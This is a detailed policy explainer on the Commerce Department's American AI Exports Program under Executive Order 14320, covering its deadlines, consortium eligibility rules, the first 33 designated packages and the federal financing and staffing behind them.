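# The American AI Exports Program: how the Commerce Department has carried out Executive Order 14320

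## What the order required and whether Commerce met the dates

The American AI Exports Program is a US government program that promotes American artificial intelligence (AI) to foreign buyers in complete packages, from the chips in a data center to the software a hospital or ministry uses. President Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create it on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14320, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). He said the program should keep the United States ahead in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from American adversaries. Two months earlier, Commerce had announced the end of the AI diffusion rule, a January 2025 regulation that would have limited AI chip exports country by country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)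 confirms that the rule never took effect in practice.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The program has therefore been called the American SI Exports Program since that autumn. The legal definition of the technology stayed the same (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), so the new name does not change the program's scope or dates.

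### Who has to do what

Section 3 of Executive Order 14320 requires the Secretary of Commerce to set up the program, after consulting the Secretary of State and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to issue a public call for proposals. The call is open to industry-led consortia, which are groups of companies that offer a package together. Each proposal must contain a full-stack package with five layers: hardware and cloud, data pipelines, AI models, security, and applications for uses such as farming or health care. The companies must also name the countries or regions they want to sell to, explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, list the federal help they want, and comply with US export controls.

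The Secretary of Commerce then chooses among the proposals, this time also consulting the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. A package the Secretary accepts becomes a "priority AI export package". Commerce calls this decision "designation".

Section 4 gives the Secretary of State the lead on financing and diplomacy. The Secretary chairs the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, an interagency body established by a presidential memorandum in June 2024. Under the order, the group is to coordinate federal financing, such as loans, guarantees and risk insurance, for the designated packages. The Secretary must also write a single government strategy for AI exports, coordinate American participation in multilateral AI projects, help partner countries make rules that suit American systems, and study the trade barriers facing American sellers. The order sets no deadline for any of these duties.

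### Two periods of 90 days

The order set two 90-day deadlines. Commerce had 90 days from the signing, until 21 October 2025, to "establish and implement" the program, and companies had 90 days from the public call to submit proposals. The order set no deadline for the call itself, so Commerce did not miss one by issuing the call more than five months after the October deadline.

The table sets each step against the date that the order required or that Commerce promised.

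| Step | Date required or promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Establish and implement the program | 21 October 2025 (order) | Commerce announced the launch on 21 October 2025 |
| Request for information from the public | None | Commerce published it on 28 October 2025 |
| End of the comment period | 28 November 2025 | Commerce extended it to 13 December 2025 |
| Call for proposals | No date in the order; "early 2026" in a Commerce statement of 16 December 2025 | Commerce announced it on 16 March 2026, opened it on 1 April and published it in the Federal Register on 10 April |
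| Last day for proposals | 30 June 2026, 90 days after 1 April | The window closed on 30 June 2026 |
| Decision on a proposal filed on the last day | About 19 September 2026 (Commerce's own target) | Commerce announced the first 33 designations on 16 November 2026 |
| Applications for specific foreign deals | 30 November 2026 | No confirmation of the opening as of early December 2026 |

### Did the launch on day 90 meet the deadline?

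On 21 October 2025, Commerce had an announcement, a website and a plan. *Commerce seeks public input on the American AI Exports Program*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, described a new site, aiexports.gov, which at that point only redirected visitors to a request for comments, and a plan for an American AI export team.

If the key word in the order is "establish", this was enough to meet the deadline, on the last day. The program had a name, a stated purpose and a place in the International Trade Administration (ITA), the part of Commerce that promotes exports. The business news site PYMNTS also understood the deadline as the date by which Commerce had to set up the program. Section 3 supports this reading, because it sets a date for creating the program in paragraph (a) but none for the call for proposals in paragraph (b). If Trump had wanted the call issued by October, he could easily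 have set a date for it too.

However, the order required Commerce to "implement" the program as well as "establish" it, and the second verb ought to add something to the first. When the 90 days ended on 21 October, no company could apply to the program, Commerce had published no eligibility rules, and there was no package for a foreign buyer to look at. A week later, in a request for information in the Federal Register, officials wrote in one passage that ITA "has established" the program and in another that the department "is establishing and implementing" it, although the deadline had passed.

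The stricter reading fits the order's wording better, but "implement" can hardly mean that Commerce had to designate packages by 21 October, day 90. Companies may take up to 90 days to answer a call, and Commerce must then consult three other departments and a White House office before it chooses. Even a call issued on the day of the signing could have left no time to evaluate proposals by then. "Implement" can reasonably mean that a call had to be open by 21 October, and by that standard Commerce was 162 days late, counting to 1 April 2026.

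Whether Commerce met the date matters little in law. Section 5 makes the whole order subject to available appropriations, and the federal government was shut down in October 2025, so Commerce could cite the shutdown to explain a delay. Under the same section, the order gives no one an enforceable right against the government, so a company could not have sued over the date.

### The autumn 2025 request for comments

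Commerce's notice of 28 October 2025 was a request for information, the usual way for an agency to collect views before it settles a program's rules. Some companies may have mistaken it for the call for proposals, since it came a week after the launch and had a closing date. Commerce asked what the later call should contain and said it would not treat a response as a commitment to pursue any project. The law firm Steptoe told clients in *Department of Commerce launches American AI Exports Program* that the call for proposals would follow the close of the comment period.

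The notice has 28 questions. Commerce first asks who the respondent is, what it sells, how much of that comes from the United States, and which foreign markets it wants help with. It then asks whether the five layers need clearer definitions, how officials should judge each layer, and what trouble a group might have covering all of them.

The longest set of questions is about the consortia. Commerce asked who should be eligible to join, whether a group should have a minimum number of members or a minimum American share, whether modular groups were a good idea, how often members might join or leave, and whether each group needed a lead company. It also asked on what terms a foreign company, such as a country's "national champion", might take part. It raised the possibility of a "trusted partner" status for foreign countries and companies, and asked what benefits it should bring.

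Commerce also asks which countries to put first, about data center ownership and operation, which kinds of federal help would be most useful, and what conditions should come with that help. Three questions concern national security, including one about how the program could advance American exports while reducing reliance on technology from countries of concern. Near the end, Commerce asks how to compare proposals, what the tradeoffs are in selecting more or fewer consortia, whether American companies outside any consortium should have access to the program, and how far the government should use it to spread technical standards abroad.

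Comments were originally due on 28 November, the day after Thanksgiving. In the *Request for Extension of Comment Deadline* (2025) from the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, a coalition of organizations objected to that date and asked for 15 more days. Commerce granted the full 15 days in the International Trade Administration's *Request for Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2025), which moved the deadline to 13 December and said that several sources had complained about the timing. The extension did not appear in print until 1 December, three days after the old deadline, so anyone who relied on the printed Federal Register would have learned of it late.

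Commerce received 238 comments. At least one large business group, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, used the extra time, sending its *AI Exports Program Comments* (2025) on 11 December.

In spring 2026, Commerce answered three of the harder questions. Foreign companies may join a consortium, within limits. Commerce may designate any number of packages. A group formed for a single foreign deal need only cover the layers that deal requires, while standing groups must still cover all five. The exception for single deals is in tension with the order, which required every proposal to include a full-stack package.

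### The call for proposals

On 16 December 2025, three days after comments closed, Commerce promised a call for proposals in early 2026. It announced the call on 16 March, near the end of what could count as early 2026 (*Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026), and began accepting proposals on 1 April (*Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, 2026). The International Trade Administration's formal notice, *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 10 April, nine days after Commerce began accepting proposals.

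The order's 90-day limit for proposals runs from the day Commerce issues the call, so it matters which of these dates counts as the call. Commerce evidently counted from 1 April, since 90 days from then is 30 June, the closing date. *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, also gives 1 April as the date of issue. Counting from 10 April gives 81 days, which is within the limit. Only a count from 16 March exceeds it, at 106 days. That count is hard to defend because Commerce wrote in the March press release that the full information and procedures would follow in a later notice, and no company could yet apply.

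Commerce kept to the order's deadline for proposals. On 6 July, the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports Program* (2026) reported 78 applications. Officials promised to review them all but gave no date for the decisions.

### Commerce's own target for decisions

The order has no deadline for choosing packages. In the April call, however, Commerce said it intended to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days of receiving it and to decide within 60 calendar days of finding it complete.

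For a proposal that arrived on the last day, Tuesday 30 June, the completeness check of 14 business days would have ended on 21 July, allowing for the Independence Day holiday that federal offices observed on Friday 3 July. The decision would have been due 60 calendar days later, on 19 September. Elsewhere, the same call gives the completeness check "14 days", without the word "business", which would make the decision due on 12 September. Commerce announced its first designations on 16 November, 58 days after the later of those dates.

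Companies that applied early may have waited much longer. By the same arithmetic, a proposal submitted on 1 April should have had an answer by about 20 June, almost five months before the announcement. Under both the order and the call, Commerce was to consider proposals on a rolling basis, so an applicant might have expected the first decisions while the window was still open. Instead, Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the first 33 came out together. Commerce may have reviewed them one at a time and held the results.

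Commerce may have excuses for the delay. It wrote only that it "intends" to decide within 60 days, so the date is a target that applicants cannot enforce. The 60 days also begin only when officials find a proposal complete, and they may ask for clarifying information first. If they had questions for a company that applied on the last day and found its proposal complete on 17 September, a decision by 16 November would be on time. The completeness check, though, would have taken eleven weeks instead of the roughly three Commerce had planned. The workload may also have slowed decisions, since Commerce had 78 applications to review and up to four other agencies to consult on each.

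Commerce has not released the facts that would settle the matter: the date of each application, the date officials found it complete, and any requests for clarification. Some of the successful groups may have learned of their selection before 16 November, because the call says Commerce notifies applicants in writing. The eight weeks therefore measure the delay to the first announced designations, and the decisions may have come sooner. For the remaining applications, of which there were up to 45, the target date had passed without any announced designation.

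### The round for specific deals

The part of the program for on-demand consortia, which form for one identified foreign deal, has slipped further than the rest. Commerce's March press release described a single call for these groups and for pre-set consortia, which are standing groups that cover all five layers and need no buyer when they apply. On a plain reading of the release, both types could apply from 1 April. The notice that followed in April covered only pre-set consortia, and Commerce put off the on-demand type to later notices or guidance.

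When Commerce announced the first designations in November, it said applications for specific export opportunities would open on 30 November, according to *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) by the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社). That is eight months after the date in the March release, and as of early December there was no confirmation that the round had opened. If it opened on time and Commerce treats it as a new public call, the order's 90-day limit applies again and companies would have until 28 February 2027 at the latest to apply.

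## How a consortium qualifies and is selected

So far, the program has full selection rules only for pre-set consortia, in the call for proposals that the International Trade Administration issued in April 2026. Suppose, for example, that an American server manufacturer wants to sell Indonesian hospitals a system that reads medical scans, and needs partners to make up a full-stack package.

### Forming the group

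The partners do not have to set up a joint company, and the group may have any number of members, but the largest supplier by value in each of the five layers has to be a member. Value means the ex-factory price (what the manufacturer charges at the factory gate) for goods and the contract price for services. If a chip company supplies $60 million of the hardware and the server manufacturer supplies $25 million, the chip company has to join.

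This makes it harder to list a small company as the provider of a layer that a larger company outside the consortium supplies. But server manufacturers often buy chips and sell them inside finished servers, and Commerce does not explain who then counts as the provider of the chips. If the server manufacturer counts as the provider, the chip company can stay outside the consortium.

One company can cover several layers, so the wording of the call would allow a consortium with a single member. A company can also join several consortia and play a different role in each.

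An anchor member leads the consortium, files its proposal and deals with Commerce. The anchor member must be organized under US law, have its main place of business in the United States and have no foreign parent, so the American arm of a Korean or German company cannot lead. It must also affirm that it has sold abroad before and can manage delivery in several countries. The governments, companies and citizens of countries of concern may not hold a majority of the anchor member's votes or equity, which could exclude a US company with no foreign parent if, for example, Chinese citizens own most of its shares.

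According to its *FAQs*, the Department of Commerce expects consortium members to have agreements in place and encourages the anchor member to describe them in the proposal. It does not ask for written consent from each member.

### The five layers and their tests

The table combines the tests in the call with the plainer layer descriptions from *AI Consortia*, a Department of Commerce page on the program's website.

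| Layer | What it covers | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware and cloud | Data centers, cooling, chips, servers, storage, networking, cloud services | 51 percent US content by value; disclosure of suppliers from countries of concern |
| 2. Data pipelines | Tools to collect, clean, label and manage data | No provider from a country of concern |
| 3. AI models | Large general models or specialized ones | 51 percent US ownership and control of the model's owner, with an alternative for open-weight models |
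| 4. Security | Protection for the models, the data and the infrastructure | No provider from a country of concern |
| 5. Applications | The finished product, such as software that reads scans | No provider from a country of concern |

A consortium must cover all five layers even if a buyer later takes only two or three. Commerce promises to interpret the layers "expansively", so a consortium need not worry much about which layer a product belongs to.

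Suppliers of the data, security and application layers do not have to be American-owned. In the example, an Indonesian or German company could supply the software that reads the scans. The anchor member must describe how the group will protect privacy and secure the system, and which American or comparable cybersecurity standards it will follow.

Commerce is stricter about models. US persons or entities must own and control at least 51 percent of any company that holds the intellectual property in the model. Commerce does not explain in the call how a publicly traded company, or a start-up with investors in several countries, should calculate this percentage. Countries of concern, their companies and their citizens may not own or control the model's owner through a voting or ownership interest. Similar rules elsewhere in the call specify a "majority" interest, but this one does not, so a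 minority stake that brings control may be enough to exclude a model.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can meet the 51 percent test another way. The model's owner may be mostly foreign if a company that passes both ownership tests handles the deployment, integration, fine-tuning, security and support. The server manufacturer could use a French open-weight model, for example, if an American company adapted it to medical scans and maintained it. Commerce will not designate a package that includes an open-weight model developed by a company from a country of concern, so the manufacturer could not use a model from the Chinese developers DeepSeek or Alibaba, even if an American company ran it. Commerce does not say whether this rule covers an American model built by modifying a Chinese one.

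### Countries of concern

Commerce takes the term from section 8521 of the 2026 defense authorization act. The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. A company counts as coming from one of them if it is incorporated or has its main place of business there, or if that country's government, companies or citizens own or control a majority of its votes or equity.

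Such a company cannot be a member, a subcontractor or a local implementation partner, meaning a firm in the buyer's country that installs or maintains the system or trains staff. If the Indonesian hospitals' usual IT contractor belongs to a Chinese group, the consortium has to find another. The consortium may leave most subcontractors and local partners out of its proposal, but it still has to check who owns them.

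The rule for hardware suppliers is narrower. If a company from a country of concern provides products or services in layer 1, the consortium must disclose them specifically, but the supply alone does not make the package ineligible. Commerce applies this to any provider, "whether a consortium member or not", which is odd because another paragraph bars such companies from membership. In practice the disclosure rule must be for ordinary suppliers, such as a Chinese manufacturer of cables or fans that end up in the data center. The call does not define the difference between such a supplier, which the consortium must disclose, and a subcontractor, which it may not use.

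The program excludes Chinese models and Chinese consortium members, but not all Chinese hardware. A memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher, *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), describes the program in the rest of its title as excluding Chinese companies and technologies, which overstates the restriction on hardware. Commerce gives no reason for treating hardware differently. Chinese parts are common in data center equipment, and a complete ban would probably have ruled out many packages.

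### The hardware test in numbers

US content is the share of value that comes from manufacturing in the United States. It includes the cost of American inputs, American assembly and American services associated with the manufacturing. It does not depend on where the company selling the equipment has its headquarters.

Suppose the hardware for the Indonesian hospitals costs $100 million and has $38 million of US manufacturing content. All the figures here are invented.

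| Hardware | Price | US manufacturing content |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in Taiwan | $60 million | $6 million |
| Servers and networking equipment assembled in Texas | $25 million | $19 million |
| Cooling and power equipment | $15 million | $13 million |
| Total | $100 million | $38 million |

The US share is 38 percent, $13 million short of the requirement, mainly because the chips make up most of the price and most of their manufacturing happens abroad. Even if all the other equipment were entirely American, US content would rise only to $46 million, so the group needs chips with more American manufacturing in them. If it bought half its chips from a US factory, and 60 percent of those chips' value counted as US content, US content would reach $53 million, enough to pass.

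Whether a package qualifies can depend on how Commerce treats design, which the definition does not mention. Much of the price of an AI chip pays for engineering, which may take place in California even when the factory is in Taiwan. If Commerce accepted $20 million of design work as a service associated with the manufacturing, the same package would have $58 million of US content and would pass. Cloud services raise a similar problem because they belong to layer 1 but nobody manufactures them.

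### What happens at 38 percent

The call has two passages on this, and they are hard to reconcile. Section IV sets the conditions a proposal must meet to be considered. The rules for data, security and applications and the bar on countries of concern have no exceptions. The hardware and model rules "are also required" unless Commerce makes an exception in a particular case, and for these exceptions section IV refers to the rule on National Champion Enterprises. That rule is for foreign companies, so if the server manufacturer and the chip company are both American, they cannot use it, and their proposal would fail if judged by section IV alone.

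Section IX, which covers the decision, is more lenient. A proposal that falls short of the 51 percent mark is "not automatically disqualified", though making reasonable efforts to reach it does not guarantee designation.

Section IX is the better guide because it deals directly with a proposal that falls short. The hardware paragraph in section IV also supports it. Under that paragraph, Commerce will presume a package has enough US content if the group shows, "through reasonable efforts", that the share is at least 51 percent. If officials learn the share is lower, they "may" ask for adjustments, but the paragraph doesn't require them to reject the package.

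At 38 percent, the group loses the presumption and has to persuade Commerce on other grounds. Officials could ask it to buy more American equipment, accept the package as it is if they considered the Indonesian market important enough, or reject it. The group would have a weak complaint against a rejection because section IV describes the test as required.

### National Champion Enterprises

A National Champion Enterprise is a foreign company that Commerce allows to be the largest provider of hardware, to provide the models, or both. Other foreign members do not need this status. For example, an Indonesian company that supplied only the hospital software could join under the ordinary rules. If it supplied the model, it would need the status unless the model were open-weight and an American company handled the deployment and support.

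Commerce reserves the exception for "exceptional cases" and decides each one separately. The consortium must name the foreign company it wants to include and explain why that company's participation advances the American national interest. The anchor member must still be American.

The exception covers only the foreign company's home country. An Indonesian company could be a National Champion Enterprise in a package for Indonesia but not in one for Malaysia. Commerce can therefore accommodate a government that wants a local company at the center of its AI system without using American diplomacy to help that company sell in other countries.

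In November 2026 the press used a term similar to "National Champion Enterprise" for American companies. Stan wrote that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly about to be named "AI national champions". EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the administration could name Nvidia among more than two dozen firms under the program. American companies cannot be National Champion Enterprises, because that status exists only to let foreign companies fill roles already open to American ones.

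### From the proposal to the decision

The anchor member files the proposal through an online portal with the National AI Center, which coordinates the review. The center is an office in the International Trade Administration and has since become the National SI Center.

A consortium must name its target markets and provide the other details that the order requires. It must also identify its foreign competitors in those markets, explain why its package would serve US interests, and say which parts may need an export license. Letters of intent from buyers are optional.

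Commerce says the case is strongest for markets with demonstrated demand, where American officials can influence a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. If the Indonesian hospitals were also considering a Chinese system, the server manufacturer should include evidence of that. Commerce may still designate a package for any foreign market.

After the completeness check, the Secretary of Commerce consults the three departments and the White House office named in the order, and decides whether the package is in the national interest. The call lists four considerations:

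- compliance with the program's requirements
- potential to advance the goals of Executive Order 14320
- national security, including export controls, the likely users and uses, and cybersecurity
- the design of the security layer and its fit with American standards or comparable ones

Commerce does not score or rank proposals, and the weight it gives each consideration can vary with the proposal and the market. It has set no cap on the number of designations and promises to designate every package it finds to be in the national interest, so in principle applicants do not compete for designation.

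The FAQs give two examples of problems that could keep a group from being selected. The group may be unable to confirm that it meets the ownership rules, or someone associated with a member may be under criminal investigation or indictment over export controls. A group could therefore be turned down because a member's employee is under investigation, even if that employee has not been charged.

A group that fails receives a notice and may submit a revised proposal with a short explanation of what has changed. The call does not require Commerce to give reasons, which makes it harder to know what to revise. It is also unclear when a group can resubmit, since the window for proposals has closed and Commerce did not set a separate one for revisions.

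### How much discretion is too much?

There are good reasons not to use a formula. A scan-reading system for Indonesian hospitals and a data center for a European ministry have so little in common that fixed weights would suit one of them badly. Some relevant facts, such as the risk that a buyer will pass chips on to China, may come from intelligence that officials cannot publish. The program's purpose is also hard to score. FDD's *American AI Exports Program* (2025), a public comment to Commerce from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supported the program as a chance for the United States to cement its lead over China. A points table could easily measure US content without measuring whether a sale would strengthen that lead.

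Companies cannot predict the result of the selection. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) complained that the government gives companies little guidance on target markets, evaluation criteria or what foreign partners want. They wanted officials to make more of the strategic choices themselves, starting with which markets matter, instead of leaving them to "whichever consortia turn up at the door", but they did not ask for a scoring formula. They feared that the program would otherwise approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway.

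This criticism is fair, though Commerce gives some guidance by saying it favors contested markets with real demand. The server manufacturer can learn from the call that a Chinese rival in Indonesia would help its case, but not whether Commerce cares more about Indonesia or Brazil, or whether a strong market would make up for 38 percent US content.

Unpredictable rules also leave room for favoritism. Without scores or a duty to give reasons, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a group failed because of its security plan or because it had weaker political connections in Washington. The lack of a cap reduces this danger somewhat, because officials do not have to reject one company to make room for another, but they can still refuse a competitor of a company they like.

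Commerce could deal with much of this and keep its discretion by publishing a list of priority markets and giving each unsuccessful group a short explanation, leaving out anything classified. Neither step would need a formula, and the explanation would make the right to resubmit more useful.

### Rules for on-demand consortia

Without a confirmed notice for the on-demand round, what is known of its rules comes from shorter descriptions.

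An on-demand group needs only the layers its deal requires. For example, if the Indonesian hospitals already had a data center, the group could offer them just a model, security and the scan-reading software. The Commerce Department said in its March 2026 press release that on-demand groups would go through the same selection process as pre-set ones.

The program's documents are less clear about who finds the deal. In the March release, on-demand groups respond to an opportunity "identified by the Program", which suggests that officials find a buyer first and companies then form a team. The FAQs and website mention an identified opportunity without specifying who identifies it, and Stan wrote in November that companies could apply for single deals. If companies can bring their own deals, many more could use this route, including those that already have a customer and want federal help to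 close the sale.

Commerce has also not confirmed which of the April tests will apply. The bar on countries of concern very likely will, given the program's purpose. The 51 percent hardware test could not apply to a deal without hardware, so a software company that could not assemble a full-stack package might find this route much easier.

A specific deal gives officials more to judge than a standing offer does. The law firm Pillsbury noted that on-demand packages will come with a signal of demand from buyers. Winter-Levy and Tawil recommend that officials ask whether the client is serious, whether the country is undecided between the United States and China, and whether the system would be costly to replace. They also want officials to check the buyer's intent, the business plan and the seller's track record, and to make support conditional on customer checks, cybersecurity and measures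 against chip smuggling. They credited Commerce with already requesting a business plan from on-demand groups, but the April call contains no requirements for these groups.

They argued that in rare cases the government should start the deal itself. Commerce and the US Trade and Development Agency, which funds early work on projects abroad, would turn a foreign partner's needs into a written request and collect proposals from American companies. The partner would choose among the eligible bids, and federal lenders would support whichever one it picked. Leaving the choice to the partner would give officials less opportunity to favor a company.

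## The first 33 packages and the support they get

David Fogel, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce in charge of ITA's overseas staff, told Congress in July 2026 that the 78 applications were probably three times the internal estimate, the Indian news agency IANS reported. That puts the estimate at about 26, fewer than the 33 packages Commerce designated in November. Fogel said the applicants included small and medium-sized businesses as well as major AI companies.

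Commerce called the 33 packages an initial group. They make up 42 percent of the applications, and there is no known public account of what happened to the other 45. Commerce may have refused some of them, but it may still be reviewing others or waiting for applicants to answer questions, and applicants may have withdrawn some.

### The menu and its companies

The designated packages are the ones American officials offer abroad. A package can be listed for the whole world, a region or particular countries, according to the Department of Commerce's website for the program. The Foreign Commercial Service does most of the selling. It is the part of ITA that works from embassies and helps American companies find foreign buyers. The buyers can be public or private, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), a law firm's summary of the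 April call. A ministry that likes a package still has to agree on the price and terms with the companies.

The menu has fewer lead companies than packages. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts 19 anchor members on the published list, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, and notes that several companies lead more than one group. By another count, the chip designer AMD leads 11 packages, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI lead one each. Anthropic is a partner in two.

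The two counts are compatible. If those five companies lead 15 packages, the other 14 anchor members lead the remaining 18, so at least one company besides AMD must lead more than one. Their compatibility does not confirm that AMD leads 11, a figure that comes only from the second count.

The number of packages a company leads is a poor guide to how much it is offering. A company can file separate packages for separate markets or partners, or put everything into one, as Nvidia did with a package that includes more than 50 companies. Even if AMD leads a third of the packages, it will not necessarily get a third of the business.

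Many of these packages compete with one another. A commercial officer talking to a health ministry may have both an AMD package and an Nvidia package to offer, and any advice in favor of one takes business from another American company.

### Three packages and the meaning of "full-stack"

Of the three packages, Nvidia's is the closest to the consortium described in the executive order. Nvidia mainly sells chips and the systems built around them, and its more than 50 partners could give a buyer a choice of suppliers for the other layers. A government that wanted a data center in its own country, run by a local operator, might find most of what it needed in the group. It would also have many companies to coordinate, and although the anchor member is responsible for the proposal, that does not determine who pays when two members' products fail to work together.

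OpenAI is the only member of its package. It can cover every layer (chips, data tools, model, security and application) by selling a managed service, in which the supplier runs the whole system and the customer uses it over a network. The customer does not have to buy or operate most of the layers.

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers and public services, is somewhere between the two because it controls most of what the customer sees but relies on other companies for some of the models. According to Stan, its package runs on Hyperforce, the company's cloud architecture, using infrastructure in the United States, and Informatica, a data management company that Salesforce owns, handles data governance. Customers use the outside models and Salesforce's own xGen family through Agentforce, a platform for AI agents that carry out tasks such as answering a citizen's request.

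What a buyer receives varies so much across these packages that "full-stack" can only mean that the consortium takes responsibility for all five layers, whether it hands them over or keeps them. This is a defensible reading of the order, which asks companies to explain who will build, own and operate the data centers and does not rule out a supplier that does all three.

However, it does weaken the April call's requirement that the largest supplier in each layer be a member. OpenAI depends heavily on other companies for chips and data centers, so a package with OpenAI as its only member meets that requirement only if Commerce treats the company selling the finished service as the provider of the hardware inside it. If Commerce does, Nvidia included its long list of partners more for commercial reasons than because the rules required it.

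Commerce counts a managed service and a foreign data center full of American servers as one package each, though they affect the buyer and the United States differently. A ministry that buys a managed service can start quickly and needs few specialists, but the supplier controls later changes in price or policy. A service run from American data centers spreads American models without necessarily exporting any American equipment. A foreign data center with American servers does more for American manufacturers and is harder for the buyer to replace.

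### What designation gives

The support has four parts:

- introductions to foreign governments, and advocacy by American officials for particular projects
- a place at AI events that the government organizes or attends
- priority when the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews an export license application
- referrals to federal agencies that finance exports and foreign projects

The Department of Commerce is inconsistent about how much help with financing companies can expect. At the top of its page on consortia, it promises "priority access to federal financing", but further down it offers only "priority routing for available Federal financing referrals". On the program's home page, *Accelerating American AI across the world*, it also offers only to help "route and expedite" requests to the right agencies. The more cautious wording is more accurate because Commerce does not control the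 lenders' money.

The support is also discretionary. EconoTimes reported from the April notice that officials may provide advocacy, license review, referrals and coordination when they decide that the help serves American interests, but that designation guarantees neither financing nor any other benefit. A company could therefore be designated for a year and receive no support. Designation is not an export contract, and it does not replace an export license.

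The value of the benefits also varies by package. A group selling servers for a foreign data center needs licenses for the chips, and its customer must pay a large sum before the system earns anything, so quick license reviews and loans could determine whether the sale goes through. A ministry can pay for software by the month, so for Salesforce or OpenAI the most useful benefit may be an introduction to the right minister.

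### Where the money could come from

The executive order refers to the financing tools of three agencies. The Export-Import Bank supports purchases of American goods and services. The Development Finance Corporation invests in projects abroad, mainly in developing countries. The Trade and Development Agency pays for early planning. The table shows how their usual tools could apply to the Indonesian hospitals in the earlier example.

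| Agency | What it can offer | What it might do for the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Export-Import Bank | Loans to foreign buyers, guarantees for commercial lenders, insurance against nonpayment | Lend the hospitals money to buy American servers |
| Development Finance Corporation | Loans, guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance | Invest in a local company that builds and runs the data center |
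| Trade and Development Agency | Grants for feasibility studies, technical assistance and pilot projects | Pay for a study of the hospitals' needs and power supply |

Each tool deals with a different obstacle. If the hospitals are creditworthy but local banks charge too much, an Export-Import Bank loan may be enough. If investors fear that a future government will seize the data center or stop them from taking money out of the country, they need political risk insurance. A feasibility study helps earlier, before anyone knows what to build. It can also favor American suppliers later, because American engineers often help write the specifications.

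The Economic Diplomacy Action Group (EDAG) is supposed to coordinate these agencies. It could, for example, have the Trade and Development Agency pay for a study while the Export-Import Bank prepares a loan for the equipment, so that the hospitals don't have to approach each agency in turn. But EDAG cannot approve the loan. Each agency decides under its own law, and the Export-Import Bank must find a reasonable assurance of repayment even if Commerce has designated the package.

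### The staff behind the menu

The Foreign Commercial Service is the lead agency for the program abroad, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026). IANS put its staff at about 200 people in roughly a third of American diplomatic posts, which is small for the job. At the July hearing, lawmakers worried about staffing and about who was responsible for what. Fogel answered that the service's offices cover about 95 percent of the world's economic output.

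That is a good answer for a company that wants to sell in larger markets, but a weaker one for a program meant to compete with China. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. and Foreign Commercial Service* (2026) explains that the posts without the service are generally in smaller economies. State Department economic officers do the commercial work there, in about 60 places under a formal arrangement with Commerce. In some of those countries, an American offer would probably face a Chinese rival, and the officer presenting it will have many other duties. Representative Young Kim made a similar complaint at the hearing, calling the government's tools strong but spread across agencies and unevenly applied at posts (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *East Asia and the Pacific Subcommittee Chairwoman Kim Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026).

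The administration has also tried to shrink the organization that runs the program. The Congressional Research Service gives these figures for ITA, with staff in full-time equivalents:

| Fiscal year | Direct funding | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $613 million | 1,634 |
| 2024 | $611 million | 1,355 |
| 2025 | $611 million | 1,213 |
| 2026, requested | $420 million | 1,085 |
| 2026, actual | $562 million | 1,297 |
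| 2027, requested | $420 million | 1,091 |

The 2026 request would have cut Global Markets, the unit that contains the Foreign Commercial Service, from 678 staff in 2024 to 313, but Congress refused. The White House wrote that request before the executive order, so it may not have had the program in mind. That explanation does not apply to the 2027 request, which came after the launch and was 25 percent below what Congress had provided for 2026, although it did not specify how much of the cut would fall on Global Markets.

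Congress has also told the service to concentrate on small and medium-sized exporters. Unless the program adds staff, officers who help Nvidia or Microsoft will have less time for small manufacturers looking for their first foreign customer.

### No known deals, and some large numbers to keep apart

As of early December 2026, no known loan, guarantee, sale or signed contract had been credited to the program. Commerce had announced the first designations less than three weeks earlier, and a government can take months to buy a data center, so the lack of deals was not yet evidence of failure.

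Commerce has published much larger figures for its export work in general. *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits ITA's Advocacy Center, which supports American companies bidding for foreign contracts, with more than $383 billion in deals since 20 January 2025. Commerce released that figure in October 2026, before it had designated any package, so none of the deals can have resulted from designation. ITA often credits the center with a part in deals that have little to do with AI, such as a $30 billion sale of Boeing aircraft to Turkish Airlines.

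At the July hearing, Commerce reported $428 billion in deals that its clients had verified for 2025, and the State Department claimed to have contributed to more than $515 billion in commercial gains since January 2025. Commerce's figure for 2025 alone is larger than the Advocacy Center's for 21 months, so the two must measure different things. The State Department may well have counted some of the same sales, so adding the three totals together could count those sales more than once.

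A sale by a designated company will not automatically belong to the program either. The International Trade Administration wrote in March that the program complements the Advocacy Center and the Foreign Commercial Service, so a company can use all three for one sale. The same is true of large chip agreements. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement with the Qatari government to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars of semiconductors, rather than a ministry choosing a package from the menu.

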